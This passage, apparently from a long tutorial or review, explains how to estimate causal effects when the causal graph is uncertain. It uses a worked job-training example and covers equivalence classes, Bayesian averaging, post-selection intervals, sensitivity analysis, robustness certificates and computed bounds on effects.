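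A lottery would reveal the mistake, but a designer could hide it by raising the direct coefficient by 0.32, which would make the simulated effect on income match the real one. However, no choice of coefficients could reproduce the rise in skill without an arrow from training to skill. It is therefore worth comparing an intervention's simulated and real effects on every measurable variable, not only on the outcome of interest.

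## Can a conclusion be made to hold across several graphs?

Without a lottery, the agency cannot tell from its records which of the three equivalent training graphs is right, but some conclusions hold in all three. For example, the effect of training on income is 0.5, 0.98 or 0.18, depending on the graph, so training raises income in every case.

### Reporting every effect

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, proposed a method that does this for any class of equivalent graphs. It is now known as IDA, for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent", and has three steps:

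1. Run a discovery algorithm to find the class of Markov equivalent graphs.
2. For each graph in the class, estimate the effect by adjusting for the parents of the treatment.
3. Report all the estimates, or the smallest and the largest.

In the training example, this settles the sign of the effect but not its size. That is enough for some decisions. If a unit of training costs 0.1, the agency should provide it under all three graphs, and if it costs 1.2, under none of them. At a cost of 0.3 or 0.7, the right decision depends on which graph is correct.

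A large class can contain too many graphs to list, but only the parents of the treatment matter. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) describes a shortcut that checks which sets of parents are possible. The data don't determine the direction of the arrows joining training to motivation and to skill, so the parents of training could be neither, motivation, skill, or both. If both were parents, training would be a collider between motivation and skill, which contradicts the independence in the data. The other three sets give the three effects.

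The shortcut doesn't record how many graphs have each set of parents, but it keeps the range of estimated effects. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) notes that the shortcut can return more distinct values than there are possible effects. Two sets of parents that imply the same effect rarely give exactly the same estimate in a finite sample, so a long list of values may overstate how much the effect varies across the graphs.

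According to *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021), the original method assumes Gaussian data that are faithful to a causal graph. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects two measured ones. Suppose nobody has measured motivation. Training, skill and income are then all dependent on one another, and six graphs fit the data. Two give an effect of 0.98, one gives 0.18, and the three in which income comes before training give 0. None gives the true effect of 0.5, though it lies within their range.

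Even that is luck, because when the programme recruits the least motivated people, the same six graphs give 0.02, −0.78 and 0. The true effect is still 0.5, so it lies outside their range, and training looks useless or harmful.

### Averaging over graphs

Another option is to weight each graph by its probability and report the average effect. By Bayes' rule,

p(graph | data) ∝ p(data | graph) · p(graph)

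where p(graph) is the prior, the probability that the analyst gives the graph before seeing the data. The data can shift weight away from graphs that fit badly. But the three training graphs fit equally well, and with the usual priors on the coefficients p(data | graph) is the same for all three. Their relative weights therefore stay where the analyst put them, however many people are in the records.

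| Prior weight on the graph that gives 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.18 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.29 |

Equal weights are also a choice, not a neutral default. Using them requires the number of graphs that give each effect, which the IDA shortcut does not provide. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) makes this count practical for large classes.

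An average can also hide disagreement about the sign of an effect. In the earlier Alzheimer's example, plaque lowers the chance of being healthy by 10 percentage points under one graph and raises it by 10 under the other. With equal weights, the average effect is zero, which is wrong under both graphs.

If the agency trusts its weights and has to decide now, the average is the right number to use. The average effect of 0.55 is below the cost of 0.7, so the agency would not offer the training. But the average does not show what a lottery would be worth. There is a one-in-three chance that the effect is 0.98, in which case the agency gives up 0.28 per person by not training. Running the lottery first would therefore be worth about 0.09 per person on average, before subtracting the cost of the lottery. If all three graphs gave 0.55, the average would be the same, but the lottery would be worth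 nothing.

Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models*, note that Bayesian work on causal discovery has mostly measured uncertainty about the graph, and less often uncertainty about effects. Averaging over graphs can allow for hidden common causes, but only if the analyst includes graphs that contain them. A graph left out of the average has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero whatever the data.

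### When the same data chose the graph

Analysts often run a discovery algorithm, pick one graph and compute an ordinary confidence interval from the same data. The interval is then too narrow, because it treats the graph as known.

Suppose ten variables are independent of one another, and the analyst has data on 500 people. A graph search with the BIC penalty keeps a false arrow only if the sample correlation is at least about 2.5 standard errors from zero. An ordinary 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval around a false arrow's effect always excludes the true value of zero. Each of the 45 pairs has about a 1.3% chance of getting a false arrow, so about 44% of datasets will produce at least one. With 10,000 people, about 10% still will.

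Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, found the same pattern in simulations with a greedy graph search. With ten independent variables, the error rate stayed above the intended 5% even with 10,000 observations. They discuss three corrections:

- **Allow for every graph.** Divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidate graphs. Four variables have 543 possible graphs, which makes the interval twice as wide. Twelve variables have more than 10²⁶, which makes it between five and six times as wide.
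- **Split the data.** Use some people to choose the graph and the rest to estimate the effect. An even split makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide and leaves less data for finding the graph.
- **Add noise to the choice.** Add random noise to each graph's score before picking the best, so that the choice depends only slightly on any one person's data. Then use a stricter error rate for the interval.

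The third is their own proposal. With n people, a noise setting ε (smaller means more noise) and a small allowance γ, an interval computed at the error rate

(α − γ) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n log(2/γ)/2))

has a true error rate of at most α. For 500 people, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a valid 95% interval is an ordinary 99.65% interval, which is about 1.5 times as wide. The correction does not grow with the number of graphs. In tests where the algorithm had to pick the right graph out of five, this method beat data splitting in almost all cases at the same interval width.

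But the guarantee applies only to the estimate from the chosen graph. With 1,000 people in the training records, ordinary 95% intervals under the three graphs run from 0.12 to 0.24, from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.91 to 1.05. If the algorithm picks the graph in which training causes motivation, the corrected interval is still around 0.98 but somewhat wider. This interval counts as correct because it contains 0.98, the value that graph's regression would give with unlimited data. Gradu and colleagues say that this value may be far from the true effect, and that a graph drawn by an expert has the same problem.

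Strieder and Drton aim for the true effect instead. For each possible size of the effect, they test whether any graph with an effect of that size could have produced the data, and keep every size the test does not reject. The result can be an interval and a separate point at zero, which accounts for graphs where the supposed effect comes before the supposed cause. They need to check only graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables, one for each causal order. Their simulations go up to 12 variables.

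They also explain why the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, does not solve the problem. A tiny change in the data can switch the chosen graph and make the estimate jump, and bootstrap intervals can fail badly for such estimates. *Dual Likelihood for Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty* (2024) builds on the same approach and repeats this warning.

This requires the strong assumption that the equations are linear with Gaussian noise of the same variance in every equation. The data then identify the graph, so only sampling error remains. The training example breaks this assumption because its noise variances are 1 and 0.36. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) also targets the true effect, using a resampling method for algorithms that rely on independence tests, such as PC.

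These corrections widen the interval to allow for errors in the graph caused by sampling variation. They don't account for an unmeasured confounder, which can lead the algorithm to a wrong graph in every sample.

### An adjustment set that survives more errors

Some adjustment sets protect against certain hidden causes. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, give an example with a treatment X, an outcome Y and two covariates, A and B, that come before X. In the assumed graph, adjusting for A, for B or for both gives the right effect. They then add edges, including double-headed ones that stand for hidden common causes, and check after each addition which sets still work. Their distance between two of these graphs is the number of edges added.

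They find that adjusting for both covariates works whenever adjusting for either one does, and can still work after five additions.

If the only confounding path in a graph is X ← A → B → Y, adjusting for either A or B is enough to block it. But if B also affects X, adjusting for A alone fails because the path X ← B → Y stays open. Adjusting for B alone fails if A also affects Y, since that opens the path X ← A → Y. Adjusting for both A and B works even if the graph has missed one or both of these effects.

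This graph could have eight more edges: those two arrows and a hidden common cause for each of the six pairs of variables. Each can be present or absent, which makes 256 possible graphs.

| Adjust for | Valid after one addition (of 8) | Valid overall (of 256) | Most additions survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 64 | 5 |

Adjusting for both is clearly the best choice, but it still fails in three quarters of the graphs. The last column gives the most favourable case, so the set does not withstand every combination of five mistakes. A single hidden common cause of X and Y is enough to make it fail, and no adjustment for A and B can repair that. Two hidden causes can also make it fail if one affects X and A and the other affects Y and A, because A is then a collider.

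The exercise also assumes that A and B come before the treatment and that every arrow already in the graph is correct. If an analyst is unsure of the order, adjusting for more variables does not give the same protection.

### Separate reasons for the same answer

A claim is safer if it follows from more than one set of assumptions. Pearl (2012), in *Robustness of Causal Claims*, makes this precise for linear models. He counts the minimal sets of assumptions in a model that are sufficient to calculate an effect from the data. A set is minimal if dropping any one of its assumptions would make the calculation impossible. If there are m such sets, the effect is *m-corroborated*. If they lead to k different formulas, it is *k-identified*.

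Pearl's example is a chain of three variables. In the training example, this could be proximity to the centre (D), training (X) and income (Y), with motivation unmeasured. If the order is known, three sets of assumptions each give the effect of training on income:

| What the analyst assumes | What may be true anyway | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause of D and X, or of X and Y | D affects Y directly or shares a hidden cause with it | Regress Y on X and D |
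| No hidden common cause of D and Y, or of X and Y | D affects Y directly, or shares a hidden cause with X | Regress Y on X and D |
| No hidden common cause of D and Y, and no direct effect of D on Y | X shares hidden causes with D or Y | Cov(D, Y) / Cov(D, X) |

The effect of X on Y is therefore 3-corroborated and 2-identified. The last formula uses D as an *instrument*, a variable that changes the treatment and is related to the outcome only through the treatment.

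In the earlier calculation with proximity, the regression gave 1.25. The instrument gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is the true effect. Because the two estimates differ, at least one assumption is false, but the analyst can't tell which from the data alone. An analyst who knows that motivated people enrol more often has a reason to prefer the instrument.

Agreement between the two formulas supports the estimated effect, because they would rarely agree by accident. For example, if proximity also raised income directly by 0.45 per unit, both would give the same wrong answer, 1.25, but a direct effect of any other size would make them disagree. Such agreement is stronger evidence than the earlier agreement on 0.98 between parent adjustment and the path method, which both relied on the same reversed arrow.

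Counting formulas can mislead. The effect of proximity (D) on training (X) also has two formulas. One is the slope of X on D, and the other is the slope of income (Y) on D divided by the slope of Y on X. But the second needs all the assumptions behind the first, plus others, so Pearl counts only one. Income is only a noisy measurement of training, and measuring it cannot reveal a hidden common cause of proximity and training.

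Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Identifying Assumptions of Average Causal Effects*, compare three assumptions, each of which is enough to calculate an effect from data. Under the *back-door* assumption, measured covariates such as motivation account for all the confounding. The *front-door* assumption allows a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, but requires a measured mediator that carries the whole effect and has no unmeasured confounding. The *two-door* assumption also requires the mediator to carry the whole effect, and uses covariates to remove confounding of the mediator.

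In the training example, adjusting for motivation gives 0.5. The front-door estimate multiplies training's effect on skill by skill's effect on income with training held fixed, which gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. It needs no data on motivation, but it leaves out the direct loss of 0.3.

Gorbach and colleagues also work out how precise an estimator can be when two of these assumptions hold together. Neither back-door nor two-door estimation is always more precise. For a yes-or-no treatment, the two-door estimate is at least as precise as the back-door estimate if the probability of each mediator value differs by a factor of at most about 5.8 between treatment and no treatment. An estimator that uses both assumptions can be more precise than one that uses either alone.

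But the combined estimators need both identifying assumptions to be true, although they tolerate errors in some of the fitted equations. A linear estimator that accepted both the back-door and two-door assumptions would drop the direct arrow from training to income and give 0.72. Comparing the separate estimates, 0.5 and 0.8, would have exposed the problem, so keeping them separate gives better protection against a wrong graph.

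### A denser graph and wider bounds

An analyst who doubts an assumption can also drop it by adding the doubtful arrow or hidden cause to the graph. The data may then no longer determine the effect, but they can still limit it to a range, from the smallest to the largest effect in any model that has this graph and fits the data. A denser graph allows more models, so with perfect data its range contains the sparser graph's range.

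*Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small simulated system. A treatment and an outcome share a hidden common cause, and two instruments affect the treatment. The false graphs add an arrow from one or both instruments to the outcome, so the analyst can no longer use those variables as instruments. Part of each range comes from the limited sample, and the last column shows the part that more data of the same kind would probably not remove.

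| Assumed graph | Whole range | Part that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| One false arrow | −0.23 to 0.59 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| Two false arrows | −0.35 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.64 |

Both false graphs give ranges that contain the correct one, so the extra arrows do not lead to a false conclusion, but they do prevent the analyst from reaching a decision. The range from the true graph is entirely above zero, which makes the treatment the better action, whereas the range from either false graph includes zero, and the recommendation is then to measure more variables.

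The experiment did not test missing arrows, which are the more dangerous mistake. Suppose proximity raises income directly by 0.2 per unit, perhaps because the centre is near the jobs, and the graph lacks that arrow. The instrument formula then gives 0.5 + 0.2/0.6 = 0.83, when the true effect is 0.5. More data would narrow the interval around 0.83 until it excluded the true effect.

Real data can leave the range wide even with an instrument. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues also estimate how having more than two children affects whether a mother works, using records from 92,000 families. When they allow for a hidden common cause, the effect is between −0.57 and 0.36. Their instrument is whether the first two children are the same sex, since parents of two boys or two girls more often have a third child. This narrows the range to between −0.33 and 0.22, based on 2,000 families. They read the result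 as suggesting a negative effect, in line with an earlier estimate of −0.12, but the range includes zero, so the sign remains uncertain.

This approach rules out very little if it allows any hidden common cause. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome with no instrument, the range of possible effects is exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. In a linear model like the training example, if motivation is unmeasured and a hidden cause can have any strength, every effect of training on income fits the records. To get a useful range, the analyst has to assume a maximum strength for the hidden cause, called a sensitivity parameter.

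## Why is robustness to a specific structural error hard to certify?

Once an analyst has set a maximum strength for a hidden cause, it becomes possible to prove something about every graph that contains one. Such a proof is a *robustness certificate*. Let e₀ be the estimated effect and N a set of graphs that includes the assumed one. A certificate for the effect proves that

|e(M) − e₀| ≤ ε for every model M that has a graph in N and reproduces the records

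where e(M) is the effect in model M. A certificate for a decision bounds the regret instead, so that in each of those models the chosen action is at most ε worse than the best one.

For example, let N contain every graph that has the same four variables as the training graph and differs from it by at most one edge. Besides the training graph, only two of these graphs fit the records. One adds Z → M, which leaves the effect at 0.5, and the other reverses Z → X, which raises it to 0.98. The estimate of 0.5 therefore has a certificate with ε = 0.48. But if N also includes the graph with a hidden common cause of training and income, no finite ε is large enough.

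Certificates for image classifiers have a similar form. They prove that the label of an image x stays the same for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, a set known as a norm ball. Suppose a linear classifier chooses the label by the sign of the score w·x + b. Moving the image by r changes the score by at most r‖w‖. If the score is 3, ‖w‖ is 2 and r is 1, every image in the ball scores at least 1 and gets the same label. Deep networks need longer proofs, but the verifier still has the whole network and can measure the distance between any two images.

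An analyst with a causal graph has neither advantage, because nobody can measure how far the assumed graph is from the true one, and the analyst cannot evaluate the true effect as a function. Certifying low regret across a wide enough range of interventions would also require much of the missing knowledge, since Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across such a range must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

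### Every effect fits the records

Suppose nobody has measured motivation, and the records contain only training and income. Training has variance 1, income has variance 2.09, and their covariance is 0.98. Choose any number β as the effect of training, and let H be a hidden common cause with variance 1:

- X = aH + noise of variance 1 − a²
- Y = βX + bH + noise of variance v

This model gives the right covariance if β + ab = 0.98, so set b = (0.98 − β)/a. It gives the right variance for income if

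v = 1.13 − (0.98 − β)² · (1 − a²)/a²

The variance v can't be negative, and it is positive whenever a² is close enough to 1. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so the model now matches the records exactly. Since β could be any number, the records are consistent with any effect. Data on skill would not help, because the direct arrow from training to income could still have any strength.

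More extreme effects require a stronger hidden cause, H. H must explain at least 46% of the variation in training for the effect to be zero, and at least 99% for it to be −10.

When the treatment and outcome each have only two values, the range is finite. Suppose half of a population takes the training, and 70% of that half have a job, compared with 40% of the other half. If everyone trained, the half who already train would contribute 35 percentage points to the employment rate. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the rate would be between 35% and 85%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20% and 70% if nobody trained. The effect is therefore between 35 − 70 = −35 and 85 − 20 = 65 percentage points.

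This range is always 100 points wide because the uncertainty about the first rate equals the share of people without training, the uncertainty about the second equals the share with it, and the two shares add up to 100%. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points. The records therefore halve the range, but adding more people to them cannot narrow it further.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

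The harm from omitting an arrow from a causal graph depends on the strength of the effect it represents, which the graph doesn't show. A useful certificate therefore has to specify how strong the missing causes can be, as well as which graphs it covers.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Cinelli, Kumor and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the debate about smoking. In the late 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a hidden common cause, such as a person's genes, could explain why smokers got lung cancer more often. The data alone could not rule this out. In 1959, Cornfield and his colleagues calculated that, because smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. Experts considered this implausible.

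Nine is the minimum even if the hidden cause raises the risk of cancer enormously. A cause that is a times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by b can produce a risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1), which approaches a as b grows. VanderWeele and Ding's *E-value*, from 2017, instead assumes that a and b are equal. For an observed risk ratio RR it is

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

For smoking this gives 17.5. In the jobs example, the ratio is 70/40 = 1.75 and the E-value is 2.9, so a hidden cause with both a and b below 2.9 could not explain the whole difference.

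For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure the strength of a hidden cause by the variation it explains. Let r_X be the share of the variation in training that it explains. Let r_Y be its share of the variation in income that training leaves unexplained. Omitting the cause then biases the estimate by

√(r_Y · r_X / (1 − r_X)) · (s_Y / s_X)

in one direction or the other. Here s_X is the standard deviation of training, which is 1, and s_Y is the standard deviation of income among people with the same training, which is 1.06. If the regression includes other covariates, all four quantities refer to the variation that those covariates leave unexplained.

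The *robustness value* is the strength at which a hidden cause with r_X = r_Y would reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = R²/(1 − R²)

When motivation is hidden, training explains 46% of the variation in income (R² = 0.46), which gives a robustness value of 59%. With 500 people, a hidden cause that explained 56% of the variation in training and 56% of the variation in income that training leaves unexplained would be enough to make the 95% confidence interval include zero.

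The table shows other combinations that would erase the estimate of 0.98, or reduce it to the true 0.5.

| Share of training explained | Share of remaining income needed for an effect of 0 | Share needed for an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 100% | 24% |
| 59% | 59% | 14% |
| 64% | 48% | 11% |
| 80% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% |

The third row describes motivation, which explains 64% of the variation in training and 11% of the remaining variation in income. Motivation would have to add about 1.2 to income per unit, twice its actual effect, to account for the whole estimate. The conclusion that training raises income therefore holds even when motivation is omitted, although the estimate is nearly twice training's true effect.

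These calculations also cover several hidden causes acting together, even non-linearly. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for software that does this analysis, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain that a single cause of the same total strength is the worst case. They also show how to judge what strength is plausible by comparing the hidden cause with a measured variable. Suppose age explains 10% of the variation in training. A hidden cause unrelated to age and three times as strong would explain 30% of the variation, or a third of what age leaves unexplained. Treating that as an upper limit requires a reason to believe that no hidden cause is more than three times as strong as age.

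If the assumed limit is too low, the certified range can exclude the true effect. Suppose the agency's analyst assumes that hidden causes explain at most 30% of the variation in training and at most 30% of the remaining variation in income. The formula then gives a certified range of 0.60 to 1.36 for the effect. The true effect is 0.5. The proof is correct, but its assumption is false, because motivation explains 64% of the variation in training.

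The robustness value covers only hidden common causes. Cinelli, Kumor and colleagues extend the approach to other errors in linear models, including missing, extra and reversed arrows. Their algorithm takes a graph and one or more sensitivity parameters, and searches for a formula, which they call a sensitivity curve, that expresses the effect in terms of those parameters and the data.

For example, suppose motivation is hidden and the analyst uses proximity to the training centre as an instrument. Proximity has a covariance of 0.6 with training and 0.3 with income. If proximity also has a separate link to income of strength s, through a direct arrow or a hidden common cause, the effect of training is

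(0.3 − s) / 0.6

The curve is at 0.5 when s is 0 and falls to zero when s is 0.3. It applies for any strength of motivation, so the analyst needs to judge only one unknown link. Cinelli and colleagues show that which parameters are useful depends on the graph, and that a formula that seems to need two parameters may need only one. Computer algebra can solve the general problem completely, but it takes too long to be practical.

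Even a small s matters if the instrument is weak. If proximity had a covariance of only 0.06 with training, an s of 0.06 would shift the estimated effect by a full unit. Errors in the data can cause a similar problem. *Stability of Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference* (2019) proves that in a linear model with as few as four variables, recovering the coefficients can magnify a small error in the covariances by an arbitrarily large factor, whichever algorithm the analyst uses.

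### Too many graphs to check

A certificate must also cover every graph in its set. There are 543 directed acyclic graphs on four labelled variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A computer that checked a billion graphs per second would need about 130 years to check all the ten-variable graphs. Allowing a hidden common cause for each of the 45 pairs of variables would multiply the number of graphs by 35 trillion.

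The number of graphs that differ only slightly from the assumed one is manageable. With 12 variables, there are 66 pairs, each of which can have an arrow in either direction or none. At most 132 graphs differ from the assumed one in a single pair, and at most 8,580 in exactly two. For five pairs, the limit is about 286 million.

But the number of changed edges is also a poor guide to the damage when graphs have hidden common causes. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) made single changes to random graphs and counted how many treatment–outcome pairs then needed a different formula. Reversing an arrow, or replacing it with a hidden common cause, affected the most pairs on average, and adding or deleting a hidden common cause affected the fewest. This count doesn't measure how far the estimates move. Adding a hidden common cause between training and income, for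 example, lets the effect take any value.

One proof can cover many graphs. Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues prove in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks* (2022) that a formula that gives the right effect in one graph also gives it in every graph made by deleting edges from that graph. In Taeb and colleagues' example with two covariates, adjusting for both is valid in 64 of the 256 possible graphs. Checking the four densest of these 64 is enough, because each of the other 60 is a subgraph of one of those four.

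The safest choice would be the graph with every possible arrow and every possible hidden common cause, but the data do not determine the effect in that graph. The analyst therefore has to rule out some edges, preferably the least plausible ones. Akbari and colleagues assume that each edge exists independently with a known probability. They then look for the set of edges most likely to be absent from the true graph, among those sets whose removal makes the effect identifiable.

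In their example, three uncertain edges have probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 of being present. The first formula is valid if the 0.9 edge is absent, which has probability 0.1. The second is valid if both 0.7 edges are absent, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first formula is therefore the better choice, although the most probable single graph in which the effect is identifiable supports the second. Even the better formula is guaranteed only a 10% chance of being valid.

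Akbari and colleagues prove that this search is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result concerns the worst case, and they also give exact algorithms and faster approximate ones. A particular small graph might still be certified, but a general method for large graphs is unlikely.

### Similar data, different effects

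An analyst might try to avoid listing graphs by protecting against every probability distribution close to the observed one. This approach, called *distributionally robust optimisation*, often measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

The training graph and the version with Z → X reversed produce the same records, so the distance between them is zero, but their effects differ by 0.48.

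Even with the right graph, a small distance between distributions does not guarantee similar effects. Suppose a motivation score is either d or −d, with equal probability. Everyone with the higher score has a job, and no one else does. The chance of training is 90% with the higher score and 10% with the lower one. Adjusting for the score gives the correct effect of training on employment, which is zero. Now change every score to 0, which moves each person by only d. The score no longer distinguishes people, so however small d is, the same adjustment gives the raw difference in employment of 80 percentage points.

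*Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models* (2023) proves that the average effect is not continuous in the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and proposes another distance that depends on the graph. If the probability of treatment given its direct causes is always between δ and 1 − δ, the average effects under two distributions differ by at most a constant times this new distance. The bound helps with sampling error, but it requires both distributions to come from models with the same known graph.

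The limits on the chance of treatment matter because, without them, an estimate can depend on very few people. Suppose half of a population has low motivation, and only 2% of that half train. Adjustment uses the results of these people, 1% of the whole population, to predict what training would do for everyone with low motivation. If they all have jobs in one dataset and none do in an otherwise identical one, the estimated effect differs by 50 percentage points. *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* (2026) describes this sensitivity in general and shows that causal estimates can be less stable than the corresponding statistical ones, especially when there are hidden common causes.

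*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) reports that distributional robustness also helps with structural errors. A causal abstraction connects a detailed model to a simpler one, such as a model of cells to a model of organs. Ideally, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the simpler model. The paper's method, DiRoCA, learns a matrix that converts the detailed variables into the simpler ones. It chooses the matrix to minimise the mismatch, averaged across interventions, under the worst noise distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the estimated ones.

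With enough data, the true noise distributions provably lie within a certain radius of the estimates with high probability. The radius shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly if the noise is not Gaussian. In that case, with six variables, halving the radius takes about 64 times as much data. The proof assumes that the graph and the coefficients are known, so it allows for error in estimating the noise but not for a missing arrow.

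Their tests of misspecification also keep the correct graph. One uses non-linear equations in the test data, and the other matches some interventions in the detailed model with the wrong ones in the simpler model. The table shows the average mismatch (lower is better) on a simulated lung-cancer problem. The Gaussian and sample-based rows use different scales.

| Test | Best rival | DiRoCA, radius from the theorem | DiRoCA, radius 2 | DiRoCA, radius 4 |
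|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear equations, Gaussian | 4.25 | 6.01 | 3.99 | 4.63 |
| Non-linear equations, sample-based | 338.7 | 500.1 | 333.0 | 327.4 |
| Wrong interventions, Gaussian | 5.63 | 6.08 | 5.55 | 6.86 |
| Wrong interventions, sample-based | 305.5 | 459.1 | 308.5 | 304.1 |

With the radius from the theorem, DiRoCA did worse than the best rival in all four tests. In each test, at least one larger radius did better, but mostly by a small margin, and the best radius varied. Felekis and colleagues suggest that training against the worst case generally guards against overfitting. That may be true, and the method clearly helped when they added a lot of noise to the test data. But the theorem does not explain the gains under misspecification, and they did not test the method by adding, removing or reversing an arrow.

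A ball of noise distributions may also be unable to cover such errors. If motivation is missing from the training model, the fitted coefficient is 0.98. The models in the ball differ only in their noise and share the same coefficients, so the predicted effect is 0.98 in all of them, however large the radius.

### What analysts can certify, and at what price

For variables with a few possible values, a computer can find the exact range of effects that fit a graph and the data. Balke and Pearl introduced the main method in the 1990s. In the jobs example, each person is one of four *response types*: they would have a job with or without training, in neither case, only with it, or only without it. Each type may or may not have trained, which makes eight unknown shares of the population. The computer then finds the largest and smallest possible effects:

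1. Require the eight shares to be non-negative and to add up to 1.
2. Require them to reproduce the observed share of people in each combination of training and employment.
3. Maximise, then minimise, the share whom training would help minus the share whom it would harm.

The answers are 65 and −35 points, as before. Every step is linear in the unknown shares, so the problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives a test, based only on the graph and the causal question, for whether a single linear programme is enough. Other cases involve products of unknowns, which make them polynomial programmes that are harder to solve.

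Duarte and colleagues automated the general method in software called autobounds. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, the user supplies a graph, a causal question, any further assumptions and the data. The software then searches for the smallest and largest answers by repeatedly dividing the problem and discarding parts that cannot contain either answer. According to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), the bounds are certified and tighten as the search continues. But the computation required can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and a difficult search may not converge.

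Much of this computation comes from the number of response types. If treatment and outcome each have n values, there are nⁿ types, and combining them with the n treatment values gives n · nⁿ unknowns. This is 81 for three values, 15,625 for five and 100 billion for ten. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) makes the programme smaller for one family of questions without loosening the bounds, but most questions have no such reduction.

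Adding every doubtful arrow to the graph, as in the previous section, gives a safe range, but it may be too wide to help with a decision. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, narrows the range by limiting the share of people for whom an assumption can fail.

Suppose a lottery offers training places to some applicants. The offer raises the share who train by 40 percentage points and the share with a job by 6. If the offer affects employment only through training, and nobody avoids training because of the offer, the effect of training on people who train because of it is 6/40, or 15 points. But the offer letter may also impress employers, which would add a direct arrow from the offer to employment. If the offer directly changes employment for at most 2% of people, the effect of training is between (6 − 2)/40 and (6 + 2)/40, or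 10 to 20 points. The whole range stays positive as long as that 2% limit is replaced by one below 6%.

This certificate covers one specific missing arrow. It holds because a direct arrow that matters for 2% of people can change the employment rate by at most 2 percentage points. The analyst still has to justify the 2%, which can't be determined from the data.

For hidden common causes, Duarte divides the population into two groups. In one, whether people are trained is unrelated to how they would fare with or without training. The other group is unrestricted. In the original jobs example, the average effect could be zero once the unrestricted group reaches 21% of the population. For example, this group could consist of untrained people who have no job and would not have one with training either. Among everyone else, 70% of both the trained and the untrained have jobs, which is consistent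 with no effect.

An earlier method by Bonvini and Kennedy also assumes that membership of the unrestricted group is unrelated to training and employment. This assumption about the hidden cause raises the threshold from 21% to 46%, so the same data look more than twice as robust. A robustness value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind it.

To check decisions, Li and colleagues test each candidate action in every graph on their list, using new simulated outcomes that they did not use to choose the action. This checks the recommendation directly, without first bounding an effect. But the test covers only the listed graphs and relies on the equations fitted for each.

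An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) adds each experimental result to the optimisation as another constraint. In the jobs example, suppose the agency trains a large random sample of the population, and 60% of them have a job afterwards. The records still allow any employment rate from 20% to 70% without training. The effect of training is therefore between −10 and 40 percentage points, a range half as wide as the original.

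Randomising people between the two options gives the strongest certificate. Suppose the agency assigns 1,000 people to training and 1,000 to no training, and everyone complies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the observed difference in employment is within about 6 percentage points of the true effect with at least 95% probability. This holds for every causal graph, including those with hidden causes, provided that one person's training does not affect another's chance of a job. However, the agency has to run the experiment, and the result applies only to this training and this population. The certificate would no longer apply if the agency later trained a whole city and graduates competed for the same jobs.
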